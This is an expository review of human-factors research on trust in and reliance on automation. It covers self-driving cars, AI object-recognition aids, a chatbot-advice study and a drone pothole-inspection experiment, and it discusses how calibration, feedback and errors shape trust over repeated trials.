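# Trust in automated driving and AI object recognition: how reliance changes over repeated trials

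## Trust, reliance and the tasks people share with automation

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. It concerns tasks that a person shares with an automatic system, such as driving a car that steers itself or searching X-ray images of luggage with software that marks suspicious objects. Because these systems are right most of the time, users learn to check them less, even though the users are there mainly for when the system is wrong.

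Overreliance on automation is older than self-driving cars. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions most later work uses, describes this case and laboratory studies with the same pattern. People who had to watch highly reliable automation while doing other tasks tended to miss its failures, whereas people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. The volunteers' inexperience and an unrealistically high failure rate might have explained this, but researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with experienced pilots and rare faults.

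After noticing a failure, an operator still has to respond to it. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants, pointed out that operators usually have to take over by hand when something has already gone wrong. The situation calls for unusual actions, and so for more skill than average, from someone who may have had little recent practice. People can also rely on automation too little. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automatic controllers and lost whatever benefit these could have brought.

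### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as a person's expectation that a system will do its part in an uncertain situation where the person could suffer harm or loss. Someone who has nothing to lose, or who already knows what the system will do, does not need to trust it. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving a task to the system, accepting its answer or watching it less. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but either can occur without the other. A driver may trust a lane-keeping system and still leave it off for a two-minute trip because switching it on is not worth the trouble. An overworked operator may rely on a system they distrust because they have no attention to spare.

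Reliability is the share of cases in which the system is correct. Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Over-trust means expecting more than the system can deliver, and under-trust means expecting less.

Suppose a system recognises road signs correctly 90% of the time in sun and 50% of the time in fog, while its user is right 80% of the time in both. Expecting the system to be 90% accurate in fog is over-trust, and expecting 50% in sun is under-trust. The user does best by accepting the system's answer in sun and relying on their own in fog. If four days in five are sunny, this policy yields 88% correct answers. Now suppose the user knows only the system's overall accuracy of 82%, which is too low for sun and too high for fog. Because 82% is slightly better than their own 80%, they accept every answer and are right 82% of the time overall. In fog, they are right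 only 50% of the time, when their own answers would have been right 80% of the time.

Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A person with poor resolution barely changes their trust when the system's capability changes a great deal. A related quality, temporal specificity, is how promptly trust follows such changes. A driver whose trust has low temporal specificity may know that fog is a problem but drive in it for several minutes before acting on that knowledge.

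More trust is therefore not always better, although Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) complain in *Trust in automated vehicles* that some researchers still try to maximize it. In *The more you know*, a driving study, Kraus et al. (2019) describe the ideal as an exact match between trust and the system's capabilities, shown by the absence of both misuse and disuse. This ideal is hard to apply because a missed failure does not prove over-trust. Checking takes time and effort, and a person who checks only as often as the risk of failure warrants will still miss some failures, a point Lee and See credit to the psychologist Neville Moray.

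### How experience feeds back into trust

Lee and See describe trust in automation as part of a closed loop. A person observes some of the system's performance and revises their trust in it. Their trust, along with other influences such as workload and perceived risk, then affects how much they rely on the system, and how much they rely on it determines what they can observe next.

People can get stuck at that last step because too little or too much trust can largely stop them from collecting evidence about the system. A driver who distrusts the steering system and steers by hand sees none of the successes that might have changed their mind. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust may not fully recover when a faulty system starts working properly again. A driver who trusts the system completely stops watching it. If the car wanders in its lane and then corrects itself, they don't notice,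 so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

How much a distrustful person can still learn about an automated system's performance depends on what the system does. An aid that highlights possible targets on a screen keeps highlighting them even if nobody acts on the marks, so a sceptic can still compare them with the raw image. But someone who runs a pump or steers a car manually cannot see how well the automation would have performed. So, other things being equal, one would expect a person who has given up on a system to change their mind more easily about an image-recognition aid than about a self-steering car.

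The loop can also magnify small differences. If two people differ slightly in initial trust, one may switch the system on while the other leaves it off, and from then on they see different things. Lee and See think that this may account for some of the large differences between individuals. According to Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, people who have no experience of a machine commonly assume that it is perfect, whereas they prefer to watch a stranger for a while before trusting them. They add that better performance after an error can restore trust, but not the initial blind faith.

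Drivers can also use a system for a long time without seeing much evidence of how reliable it is. In the road-sign example, a newcomer who tries the system ten times in sun has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no error, and learns nothing about how it performs in fog. Walker and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations encountered rather than by hours or kilometres. Reading the manual is of limited help, because drivers tend to forget limits they never encounter on the road.

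### Trust compared with self-confidence

People deciding whether to rely on a system can instead do the job themselves. In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants could run the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Participants rated their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence, meaning how well they thought they would do without the controllers. They tended to use the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to work by hand otherwise.

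*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports a statistical model that accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three controllers. The model also included self-confidence and each person's standing bias for or against automation, so not all of the explained variance can be attributed to trust.

Comparing trust with self-confidence explains choices that trust alone would not. Someone who correctly expects the road-sign system to be right 90% of the time in sun, but wrongly believes that they themselves are right 95% of the time, will turn down its help even though their trust is perfectly calibrated. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, although the researchers had matched its performance exactly to the participants' own. They also cite a study in which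 a vehicle navigation aid's errors lowered trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that participants with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more in a simulated warehouse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, start with actual reliability and predict that use will depend on the difference between the aid's reliability and the unaided person's. People rarely know either reliability, so they have to act on their impressions of both.

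### Supervising a car

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels by how the car and the driver divide the work. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car also watches the road under set conditions. The driver may do something else, such as watch a video, but must resume control when the car gives a warning called a takeover request. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in 2022 (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025, *How Can I Trust You?*).

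Drivers who watch a video are therefore using a Level 3 system as its makers intended, but with a Level 2 system they are failing to do their part of the task, which is to watch the road.

A takeover request tells the driver that the system has reached a limit, meaning a situation it cannot handle. A silent failure comes without warning. For instance, the car may drift across a lane line while the dashboard still shows the system as active. Ebinger and colleagues point out that even at Level 3, drivers must still detect certain vehicle failures themselves. A takeover request shows the driver that the system cannot handle the situation but can recognise this. A driver who notices a silent failure has reason to doubt both the system's ability to handle the situation and its ability to recognise its own limits.

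### Recognising objects with an AI aid

In a recognition task, a person looks at an image, the AI offers an answer, and the person accepts or overrules it. Each round is a trial, and because a trial takes only seconds, researchers can track trust over hundreds of them. How much a person learns from a trial depends on whether they find out the right answer. An experimenter can tell them, but a security officer who lets a bag through may never find out what was in it.

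A person or machine deciding whether something is present can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to report something that is there, and a false alarm is a report of something that is not. A single reliability figure does not distinguish between them. A detector that catches 90% of weapons and wrongly flags 10% of harmless bags is right 90% of the time, but if only one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, eleven of every twelve alarms are false. An officer who sees mostly false alarms may reasonably come to ignore them, which is dangerous because some of the alarms are real.

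Users react differently to false alarms and misses. In the research Patton reviews, frequent false alarms made people respond to alarms slowly or not at all. Frequent misses made them less willing to accept the system's silence, and they glanced more often at the task it was supposed to be handling. Many authors therefore distinguish "compliance" with alarms from "reliance" on silence, which is a narrower meaning of "reliance" than the usual one.

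Researchers compare detectors, whether human or machine, using a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"). It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every image yields some amount of evidence for a target. Images with a target yield more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the detector responds "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The value of d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations around each. A detector that guesses scores zero, and the luggage detector above scores about 2.6. If its designers lower the threshold until it catches 98% of weapons, it will wrongly flag about 30% of harmless bags. This changes which errors the officer encounters, but d′ stays the same because the detector is no better at telling weapons from harmless items.

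### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) counted thirty measures in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. Studies of driving and recognition rely mostly on participants' ratings, their choices between relying on themselves and relying on the system, their gaze, and their interventions.

Ratings are the most common way to measure trust. Ebinger and colleagues, for example, used an intercom to ask drivers eight times in each drive how much they trusted the system at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. A single question interrupts the task only briefly and can track rapid changes. A long questionnaire covers more aspects of trust, but researchers must either stop the task to give it or wait until the end and rely on participants' memory. Kohn and colleagues report that even the most popular questionnaire,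 a twelve-item checklist, is biased towards positive answers. Ratings also cannot replace measures of behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024) found in *The relationship of trust and dependence* that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

Researchers can measure reliance directly by observing whether participants hand over the task or keep it, and whether they accept the system's answer or reject it. However, agreement with the system is a poor measure of acceptance. On a yes-or-no question, a person who is right 80% of the time and a system that is right 90% of the time will agree on 74% of trials if their errors are independent, even if neither influences the other. Some researchers therefore have the participant answer first and count only the trials on which the system then disagrees. The reason for the choice is still uncertain, since busy people may accept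 an answer because they have no time to question it.

Researchers can record gaze continuously without interrupting the driver. Hergeth and colleagues, in *Keep your scanners peeled* (2016), found that drivers who reported more trust monitored less often, and argued that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than other behaviour. The relation was modest, with a correlation of about −0.27 among 35 drivers in Patton's tabulation. Eye trackers also record only where drivers look. A driver may watch the road while thinking about something else, or look up from a film out of boredom rather than distrust of the automation.

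Interventions such as braking or taking the wheel are fairly strong signs of distrust when no takeover request prompted them. Not intervening is much harder to interpret, because a driver who does nothing may be content with the system or may not have noticed a problem. People also dislike switching between automatic and manual control, as Lee and Moray proposed, so distrust may have to build up for some time before anyone acts on it. Researchers sometimes also measure response time, reasoning that a person who trusts too much will be unprepared and therefore slow, but Kohn and colleagues found mixed evidence for this.

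## Recognition experiments with many trials

In most recognition experiments, participants answer before they see the computer's suggestion and can then change their answer, so researchers also learn how well each person does alone. The "AI" is often a script, so researchers can choose how often it is right and which errors it makes.

### How one trial changes trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every trial. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then wrote about famous people for four minutes, a task meant to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw one of the pictures beside a new one and chose the one they remembered. They then read an algorithm's suggestion, "left" or "right", and chose again. After seeing whether their final choice was correct, they rated their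 trust in the algorithm on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

With only two pictures to choose from, anyone who learned whether their final choice was correct could also work out whether the algorithm had been right.

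| Participant's first answer | Algorithm's suggestion | Participant's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Suppose a participant's trust is at 70, and she correctly remembers the picture on the left, but the algorithm suggests the one on the right. If she switches to the algorithm's suggestion, her final answer is wrong and her trust falls by 5.0 points on average, to 65. If she keeps her answer, she is right and her trust falls by 3.7 points, to 66.3, even though the algorithm made the same mistake. Each trial on which she and the algorithm are both right raises her trust by 1.2 points, so she would need four or five of them to get from 65 back to 70.

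Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by how good it was at the time. Yang and colleagues found this bias only for the algorithm's errors. When the algorithm was right and the participant had first been wrong, trust rose by about the same amount whether or not the participant took the advice. One weakness of the evidence for the bias is that participants chose when to take the advice. They may have taken it more often when their trust was high, and high trust can drop by a larger amount.

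Trust also depended on whether the participant's own first answer had been right, which Yang and colleagues call a contrast effect. A correct suggestion raised trust more when that answer had been wrong. A wrong suggestion that led to a wrong final answer lowered trust by 5.0 points if the first answer had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong. The difference between these two drops was only marginally significant, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7% of the time.

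Yang and colleagues regard both effects as irrational, which seems too harsh for the contrast effect. Someone deciding whether to follow an aid needs to know how it performs on the images they would get wrong themselves, and a suggestion that confirms a correct memory is poor evidence of that.

An error lowered trust almost three times as much as a success raised it. Earlier studies had found the same imbalance, but they included only one or two failures among dozens of successes, so the failures might have stood out because they were rare. Here the least reliable algorithm erred in 12 of its 40 trials, and an error still changed trust more than a success did. The size of these changes did not differ detectably between the three groups, but the number of errors did. After the last trial, trust averaged 57 with the 70% algorithm, 74 with the 80% one and 82 with the 90% one. If one error cancels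 about three successes, trust should hold roughly steady when an aid is right three times in four. Individuals differ from these averages, and *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorts people into types by how their trust changes.

### Which errors cost most

The contrast effect suggests that an error should damage trust more when the user finds the image easy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, credit this finding to Dzindolet and to Madhavan, and say it occurs because people notice errors more readily on easy tasks.

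For *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. The students at first considered their decision aid trustworthy. But Love, Gronau and colleagues note in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) that the students ended up preferring their own judgement, even though the aid was more accurate. This can happen if a student readily notices when the aid misses a soldier in plain view, but has no such reminder of the soldiers that the aid found and the student overlooked.

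In another target-detection task, Madhavan and colleagues directly tested the effect of errors on easy trials. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones. In both experiments, participants who saw the aid err on easy trials mistrusted it and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they needed it most. They also began to report targets on weaker evidence and performed worse overall.

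Suppose half the images are easy and half are hard. A user alone is right on 99% of the easy images and 60% of the hard ones, while the aid is right on 80% of both. If the user answers the easy images and leaves the hard ones to the aid, they are right about 90% of the time. The aid's mistakes on easy images do no harm then, because the user answers those alone. But if those mistakes lead the user to stop using the aid, accuracy falls to about 80%. It is natural to expect an aid that fails on easy images to fail on hard ones, because people usually do, but what is hard for software can differ from what is hard for people. Madhavan and colleagues recommend telling operators specifically where an aid is weak.

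In the same experiments, misses and false alarms had similar effects, but other researchers have found differences. Dixon and Wickens reported in 2006 that false alarms mainly affected how people responded to alarms, while misses mainly affected how much they trusted the aid when it was silent. The two effects were largely independent. In a 2007 study by Dixon and colleagues, frequent misses again reduced only trust in the aid's silence, but frequent false alarms reduced both that trust and responses to alarms. False alarms also harmed performance on the task the aid supported more than misses did, and harmed performance on a simultaneous task at least as much. Dixon's group suggested that false alarms had lowered trust in the system as a whole.

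People can waste a lot of effort if an aid's false alarms make them stop trusting it when it raises no alarm. Most of the alarms from the luggage detector in the earlier example are false, but it is wrong about only one in 900 of the bags it doesn't flag. An officer who reacts to the false alarms by searching unflagged bags more carefully puts that effort into the bags least likely to contain what the officer is looking for.

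False alarms may have this wider effect because they are hard to overlook. After each one, the officer opens a bag and finds nothing, whereas most misses go unnoticed.

### Aids that improve or get worse

If each success adds a little trust, an aid that improves should regain its users' trust. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, published in *Human Factors*. Over 300 trials of colour identification, one group used an aid that improved from 50% to 100% correct, and another used one that declined from 100% to 50%. When there are only two possible answers, 50% correct is no better than guessing.

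Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) report that trust fell in both groups in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, a follow-up from the same laboratory. According to a post by Dalhousie University, where the laboratory is based, trust in the improving aid kept dropping even after the aid had become perfectly reliable. Based on Yang and colleagues' figures, a run of 25 correct suggestions should have raised trust by at least 30 points.

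The post offers two explanations. Participants who started with a very poor aid may have decided early that its suggestions were not worth considering, and then seldom checked whether the aid had improved. Nobody told the participants which answers were correct, so they also could not know that the aid was getting better unless they checked for themselves.

Participants' accuracy rose as the aid improved, so they must have been following some of its advice. But this does not show that they followed it more often than before. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time alone and accepts the aid's answer in 30% of disagreements. If the aid is right half the time, accepting its answer does more harm than good, and the person's final accuracy is 67.5%. If the aid is always right, the same behaviour gives a final accuracy of 82.5%, which is 15 points higher.

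Holland and colleagues therefore measured reliance directly. Online participants judged whether a pattern of squares, split 51 to 49, was mostly blue or mostly orange. They answered once before seeing the aid's suggestion and once after, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to the aid's answer when the two disagreed. The aid's reliability changed by ten percentage points after each block of 50 trials.

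This time, reported trust stayed level in both groups, and reliance followed the aid's reliability only weakly. Switching rose by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about three with the declining one. The difference between the two trends was clear, although neither trend was statistically significant by itself.

Holland and Neyedli (2025, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*) tested whether feedback would help by telling 80 participants the right answer after every trial of a similar task. Trust again stayed level in both groups, and it was higher among those who had started with a perfect aid. The statistical test seems to count each person's several block averages as separate observations, which would make this difference look more certain than it is. Lack of feedback therefore cannot fully explain why trust did not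 recover. The lasting gap between the groups fits the idea that first impressions persist, but a first impression would have to be very strong to survive 50 trials in which a once-perfect aid was wrong half the time and participants were shown every error.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yang and colleagues, whose participants adjusted their trust after every trial. How the researchers asked about trust may have mattered. Yang's participants rated the algorithm immediately after learning whether their final choice was correct, which encourages a small adjustment. Holland and Neyedli asked participants only once every ten trials whether they agreed that they could trust the system, and some may have judged its whole record. By the end of the session, both aids had been correct on 75% of all trials, although one had become perfect and the other useless.

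Gradual changes are also hard to detect. An aid that improves from 80% to 90% makes about ten errors in one block of 50 trials and five in the next. But an aid that stays at 85% will show a difference at least that large between two blocks about one time in five. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people's observations of such changes diverged from what probability theory would predict. Other laboratories use sudden changes, as in the vessel-classification experiments of *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*

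People do react to reliability when it is easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues had 36 students each classify 1,200 shapes as circles or ellipses. The students worked with an aid that was right 82% of the time in one session, with a different aid that was right 50% of the time in another, and alone in a third. Each aid had its own on-screen character. Students took longer to reach correct answers with the 50% aid than with no aid. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random from trial to trial. Performance then depended less on the aids' reliability and more on whether each suggestion was correct.

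Both research groups excluded participants whose behaviour may have been informative. Zhang and colleagues dropped four students who got most of the difficult shapes wrong when the 82% aid misled them, on the grounds that they were not engaging with the task, but they could equally have been over-trusting the aid. Holland and colleagues dropped 59 of their 139 recruits for doing little better than chance before seeing the aid's advice. Some were presumably clicking at random, but those who found the colours hard to judge had the most to gain from a good aid.

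### Moving part of the way towards the machine's answer

With only two possible answers, people must accept or reject a suggestion entirely. Love and colleagues used a task in which they could compromise. Their 89 participants watched a display of blue and orange dots and estimated the proportion of each colour on a slider. They then saw a machine's estimate, gave a second estimate of their own and learned the true proportion. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

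weight of advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

Here A is the person's first estimate, R is the machine's recommendation and B is the person's second estimate. If someone first estimates that 46% of the display is blue, the machine recommends 52% and the person moves to 49%, the weight is (49 − 46) / (52 − 46), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the recommendation and 1 if they copy it.

At first the machine's estimates were always within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. For the next 20 trials they could be up to 10 points off, and then they became accurate again. The average weight of advice fell from 0.57 to 0.32 and then rose to 0.46, so participants regained a little over half of the reliance they had lost. Practice might explain part of the shortfall, because participants' own first estimates improved slightly during the session. But their second estimates were now less accurate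 than in the first phase, which suggests they were relying on the machine too little.

Even in the first phase, participants relied on the machine too little. Their first estimates were off by 3.06 points on average and the machine's by 0.75. Their second estimates, which combined the two, were off by 1.58, so copying the machine would have more than halved their error. But while the machine was inaccurate, they gave its estimates a sensible weight. Their second estimates were then off by 2.75 points, slightly less than their first estimates (2.91) and far less than the machine's (5.00), because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

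Love and colleagues also examined how people react to surprising advice. When the machine's estimate is far from their own, someone who doubts the machine will move a smaller share of the way toward it, and someone who doubts themselves will move a larger share. The researchers fitted a model of each habit and a simpler model, in which the person always moves the same share of the distance, to every participant's answers. The simpler model fitted best for 63 of the 89 participants in the first phase and 50 in the last. It fitted best for 36 people in both phases and for 77 in at least one. Love and colleagues call this averaging, although the model also fits a person who always copies the machine or always ignores it.

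Participants still moved about halfway towards the machine's first inaccurate estimate, giving it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 on the trial before. The weight fell much further once they had seen the true proportions, so learning that the advice was wrong probably mattered more than how odd it seemed.

Love and colleagues suggest a reason why reliance is easier to lose than to regain. Someone who believes that a machine is always close to the truth has to reconsider after a single wild estimate. But several good estimates may not change the mind of someone who believes that its accuracy varies, because even an erratic machine is sometimes right.

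### Learning what an AI's confidence means

AI systems often display how confident they are in each answer, so users can rely on them more for some images than others. But many systems are overconfident, so these figures can mislead users. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this.

In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants watched moving dots for one second and then saw which colour the AI had identified as more numerous, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw whether their judgement was correct. Both colours actually had the same number of dots, so looking harder could not help. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence was the only useful clue.

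Each participant worked with one of four versions of the AI. With the standard version, the best rule was to accept answers given with more than 50% confidence. The best cut-off was 75% for the overconfident version and 25% for the underconfident version. The reversed version was probably right when its confidence was low and probably wrong when its confidence was high.

Between the first ten trials and the last ten, participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with the standard AI, from 55% to 87% with the overconfident one and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. With the reversed AI it rose from 42% to 69%. Participants in the reversed group started below chance because they took high confidence as a sign that the AI was right. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of them failed to exceed 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in the other three groups.

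Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into the probability of being right that a participant assigns to it, v:

log [v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log [c / (1 − c)]

In the model, b represents baseline trust, which applies whatever confidence the AI reports, and w represents how strongly the participant responds to the reported confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to the gap between what the participant expected and what happened. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69, so when the AI reported 60% confidence, a typical participant gave it about a 71% chance of being right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so a typical participant gave the AI just under a one-in-three chance of being right when it reported the same confidence.

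By the end, the people who had learned to use the reversed AI had a strongly negative w, which means that they took high confidence as a sign that the AI was wrong. Those who had not learned had a w close to zero. They had stopped taking high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but did not take it as a sign of error either.

Holland and Neyedli's participants also received feedback on every trial, but their trust did not follow the aid's reliability. Li and Steyvers's participants had an easier task to learn because the confidence figures meant the same thing throughout the session, they had to judge the AI itself on each trial, and they earned a cent for each correct judgement.

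### Judging an adviser without learning the right answers

Outside the laboratory, people may learn the right answer late or never. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared people who received feedback with people who did not. The participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot, so the results apply to image recognition only by analogy. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI language model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

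In the largest comparison, 420 students first answered 30 questions alone, then received advice from an assistant on five of them. The assistant was right about the first four questions for half the students and wrong about all four for the others. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for a wrong answer to it.

Among students who conversed with the assistant and learned the right answer after each question, the assistant persuaded 67% on the fifth question if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Among those who never learned the right answers, it persuaded 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

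Some students received only a one-line recommendation, with no argument or conversation, which is closer to what a recognition aid provides. Among students who received feedback on the right answers, 25% followed the previously helpful assistant and 6% followed the unhelpful one. Without feedback, 19% and 16% did. These recommendations persuaded fewer people, but the assistant's track record again mattered only when students received feedback.

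People without feedback noticed bad advice to some extent. In a separate experiment with 128 students, also without feedback, Jones and colleagues asked how often the assistant had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the assistant that had been right about the first four questions and 4.0 for the one that had been wrong about them. Even so, the two were equally persuasive on the last question, at 90% and 89%. In Holland and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants' reliance shifted slightly with the aid's quality, while their reported trust did not change.

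Even without feedback, participants in the colour task could notice that an improving aid agreed with them more and more often. A person who is right 75% of the time will agree with a coin-toss aid on half the trials and with a perfect aid on three-quarters of them. Jones and colleagues had removed this clue by making the assistant agree with each student's initial answer on exactly two of the first four questions, whether it was helpful or not. Everyday users would often have the clue, but it is only as good as their own judgement, because a better aid will disagree more with someone who is usually wrong.

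Without feedback, people can also recognise an error when they already know the answer. In the 128-student experiment, the assistant's first question was one the student had answered with high confidence. When the assistant disagreed with the student, it succeeded 88% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 54% if it was arguing for a falsehood. This advantage disappeared on the last question, which the student had been unsure about. The same limitation should apply to images. A user without feedback can judge an aid mainly on the easy images, and may never see how well it does on the hard ones, where they need it.

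### Danger, boredom and divided attention

A wrong answer in these experiments costs the participant a little money at most. Yang and colleagues paid bonuses of one to five dollars for good performance, and Li and Steyvers paid no more than fifty cents. Lee and See's definition of trust concerns situations in which a person could suffer harm or loss. Someone who lets an algorithm choose between two photographs may be far less willing to let it steer a car at motorway speed.

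The aids also fail far more often than a product people would buy. Yang and colleagues' in-person participants finished their 40 trials in about nine minutes, so even the best algorithm made an error roughly every two minutes. Participants did not have to stay alert for hours in case of a single failure. Each trial also required an answer, whereas drivers supervising a car can let their attention lapse without anything happening.

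Most participants only had to look at the images, and people rarely miss automation failures when they have no other work. Dixon and colleagues, however, gave their participants a second task, and the false alarms harmed performance on that task too.

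## Online experiments that pair object recognition with driving

Few researchers have studied recognition and driving with the same method, but Seiji Yamada's laboratory in Tokyo has. Its researchers assess trust by comparing what people choose to do with what would have worked better, rather than by asking them how much they trust an automated system. They count it as over-trust when someone relies on a system that is performing worse than that person would. They then show the person a calibration cue, a signal meant to make them reconsider.

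### Inspecting roads with a drone

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had people fly a simulated drone along a route and look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose automatic or manual inspection. In automatic mode, the drone's result appeared for three seconds beside a picture of the road, so an attentive participant could spot a mistake. In manual mode, participants judged the picture themselves. They were not told the right answers in either mode.

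Participants read in the instructions that people got about 75% of manual inspections right, and that the automatic inspection was very reliable, though its reliability could vary with the weather. For the first six checkpoints the weather was good and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the view darkened and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. Its sensitivity, d′, fell from 1.8 to 0.1, which is barely better than guessing. An on-screen indicator showed the current reliability throughout.

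Participants' manual inspections were about 81% correct in good weather and 86% in the storm. The best policy was therefore to rely on the drone until the storm began and inspect by hand from then on.

Okamura and Yamada define over-trust and under-trust with four probabilities. P_auto and P_man are the actual chances that the system and the person will get the task right. P_trust (the person's trust in the system) and P̂_man (their self-confidence) are the person's estimates of those chances.

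Over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

Under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

The first inequality in each definition concerns beliefs, which the researchers infer from the person's choice. Choosing "Auto" suggests that the person expects the system to do better than they would, as in Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence. The second inequality concerns actual performance, and Okamura and Yamada could tell whether it held because they controlled the drone's reliability and had designed pictures that people could usually judge correctly.

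One automatic choice in the storm might be a slip, so the detection rule covers three checkpoints at a time. The computer flags each checkpoint where the participant chooses "Auto" although manual inspection would be better. It shows a cue if it has flagged the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two. For example, a participant in the storm who chooses automatic, manual and then automatic inspection gets a cue, but one who makes two manual choices between the automatic ones does not.

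The cue appeared just after the participant pressed "Auto". One group saw a red warning triangle, a second heard a falling tone, a third read "This choice might not be a good idea", and a fourth saw a cartoon drone with expressive eyes. A control group got no cue. The table compares the first six checkpoints with the tenth to fifteenth, when participants could receive cues.

| Cue | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | d′, storm | Accuracy, storm |
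|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

The control group, which received no cue, could see the storm and the indicator but chose manual inspection only slightly more often, a rise that could easily be due to chance. All four cued groups chose manual inspection significantly more often in the storm than before it, but only the group with the written message did so significantly more often than the control group. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the word "choice" helped because it pointed to what the participant could do differently, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

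The written message also improved sensitivity significantly compared with no cue. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, but the experiment had little ability to detect a difference because each person contributed only six inspections in the storm. The average accuracies are about what one would expect from how often people chose to inspect by hand. Someone who inspects 22% of the pictures by hand with 86% accuracy, and leaves the rest to a drone that is right half the time, will be right about 58% of the time. Raising the manual share to 63% increases this to about 73%.

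Okamura and Yamada analysed only 116 of their 194 participants. The other 78 steered the drone too far off the route and did not reach fifteen checkpoints in time. The analysed groups ranged from 18 people with the triangle to 29 with the written message. The results therefore describe people who could handle the simulator, and random assignment no longer fully guarantees that the groups were alike.

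The deadline may also have discouraged manual inspection. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. The researchers expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15, and the flight to the next checkpoint another 10. By these estimates, the best policy of six automatic inspections and sixteen manual ones would take 520 seconds. Some people in the control group may have known that the drone had become unreliable and used it anyway to finish on time.

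### What a choice reveals about trust

These inequalities do not match the usual definition of over-trust. Suppose a drone is right 85% of the time, its user believes it is right 95% of the time, and the user alone would be right 75% of the time. The user overestimates the drone, but the rule does not flag them because relying on it is still the better choice. Now suppose someone correctly believes that the drone is right 50% of the time in the storm, but wrongly thinks they would be right only 40% of the time on their own. The rule flags this person for over-trust even though their trust in the drone is calibrated. They underestimate their own accuracy, and a warning about the drone would not correct that.

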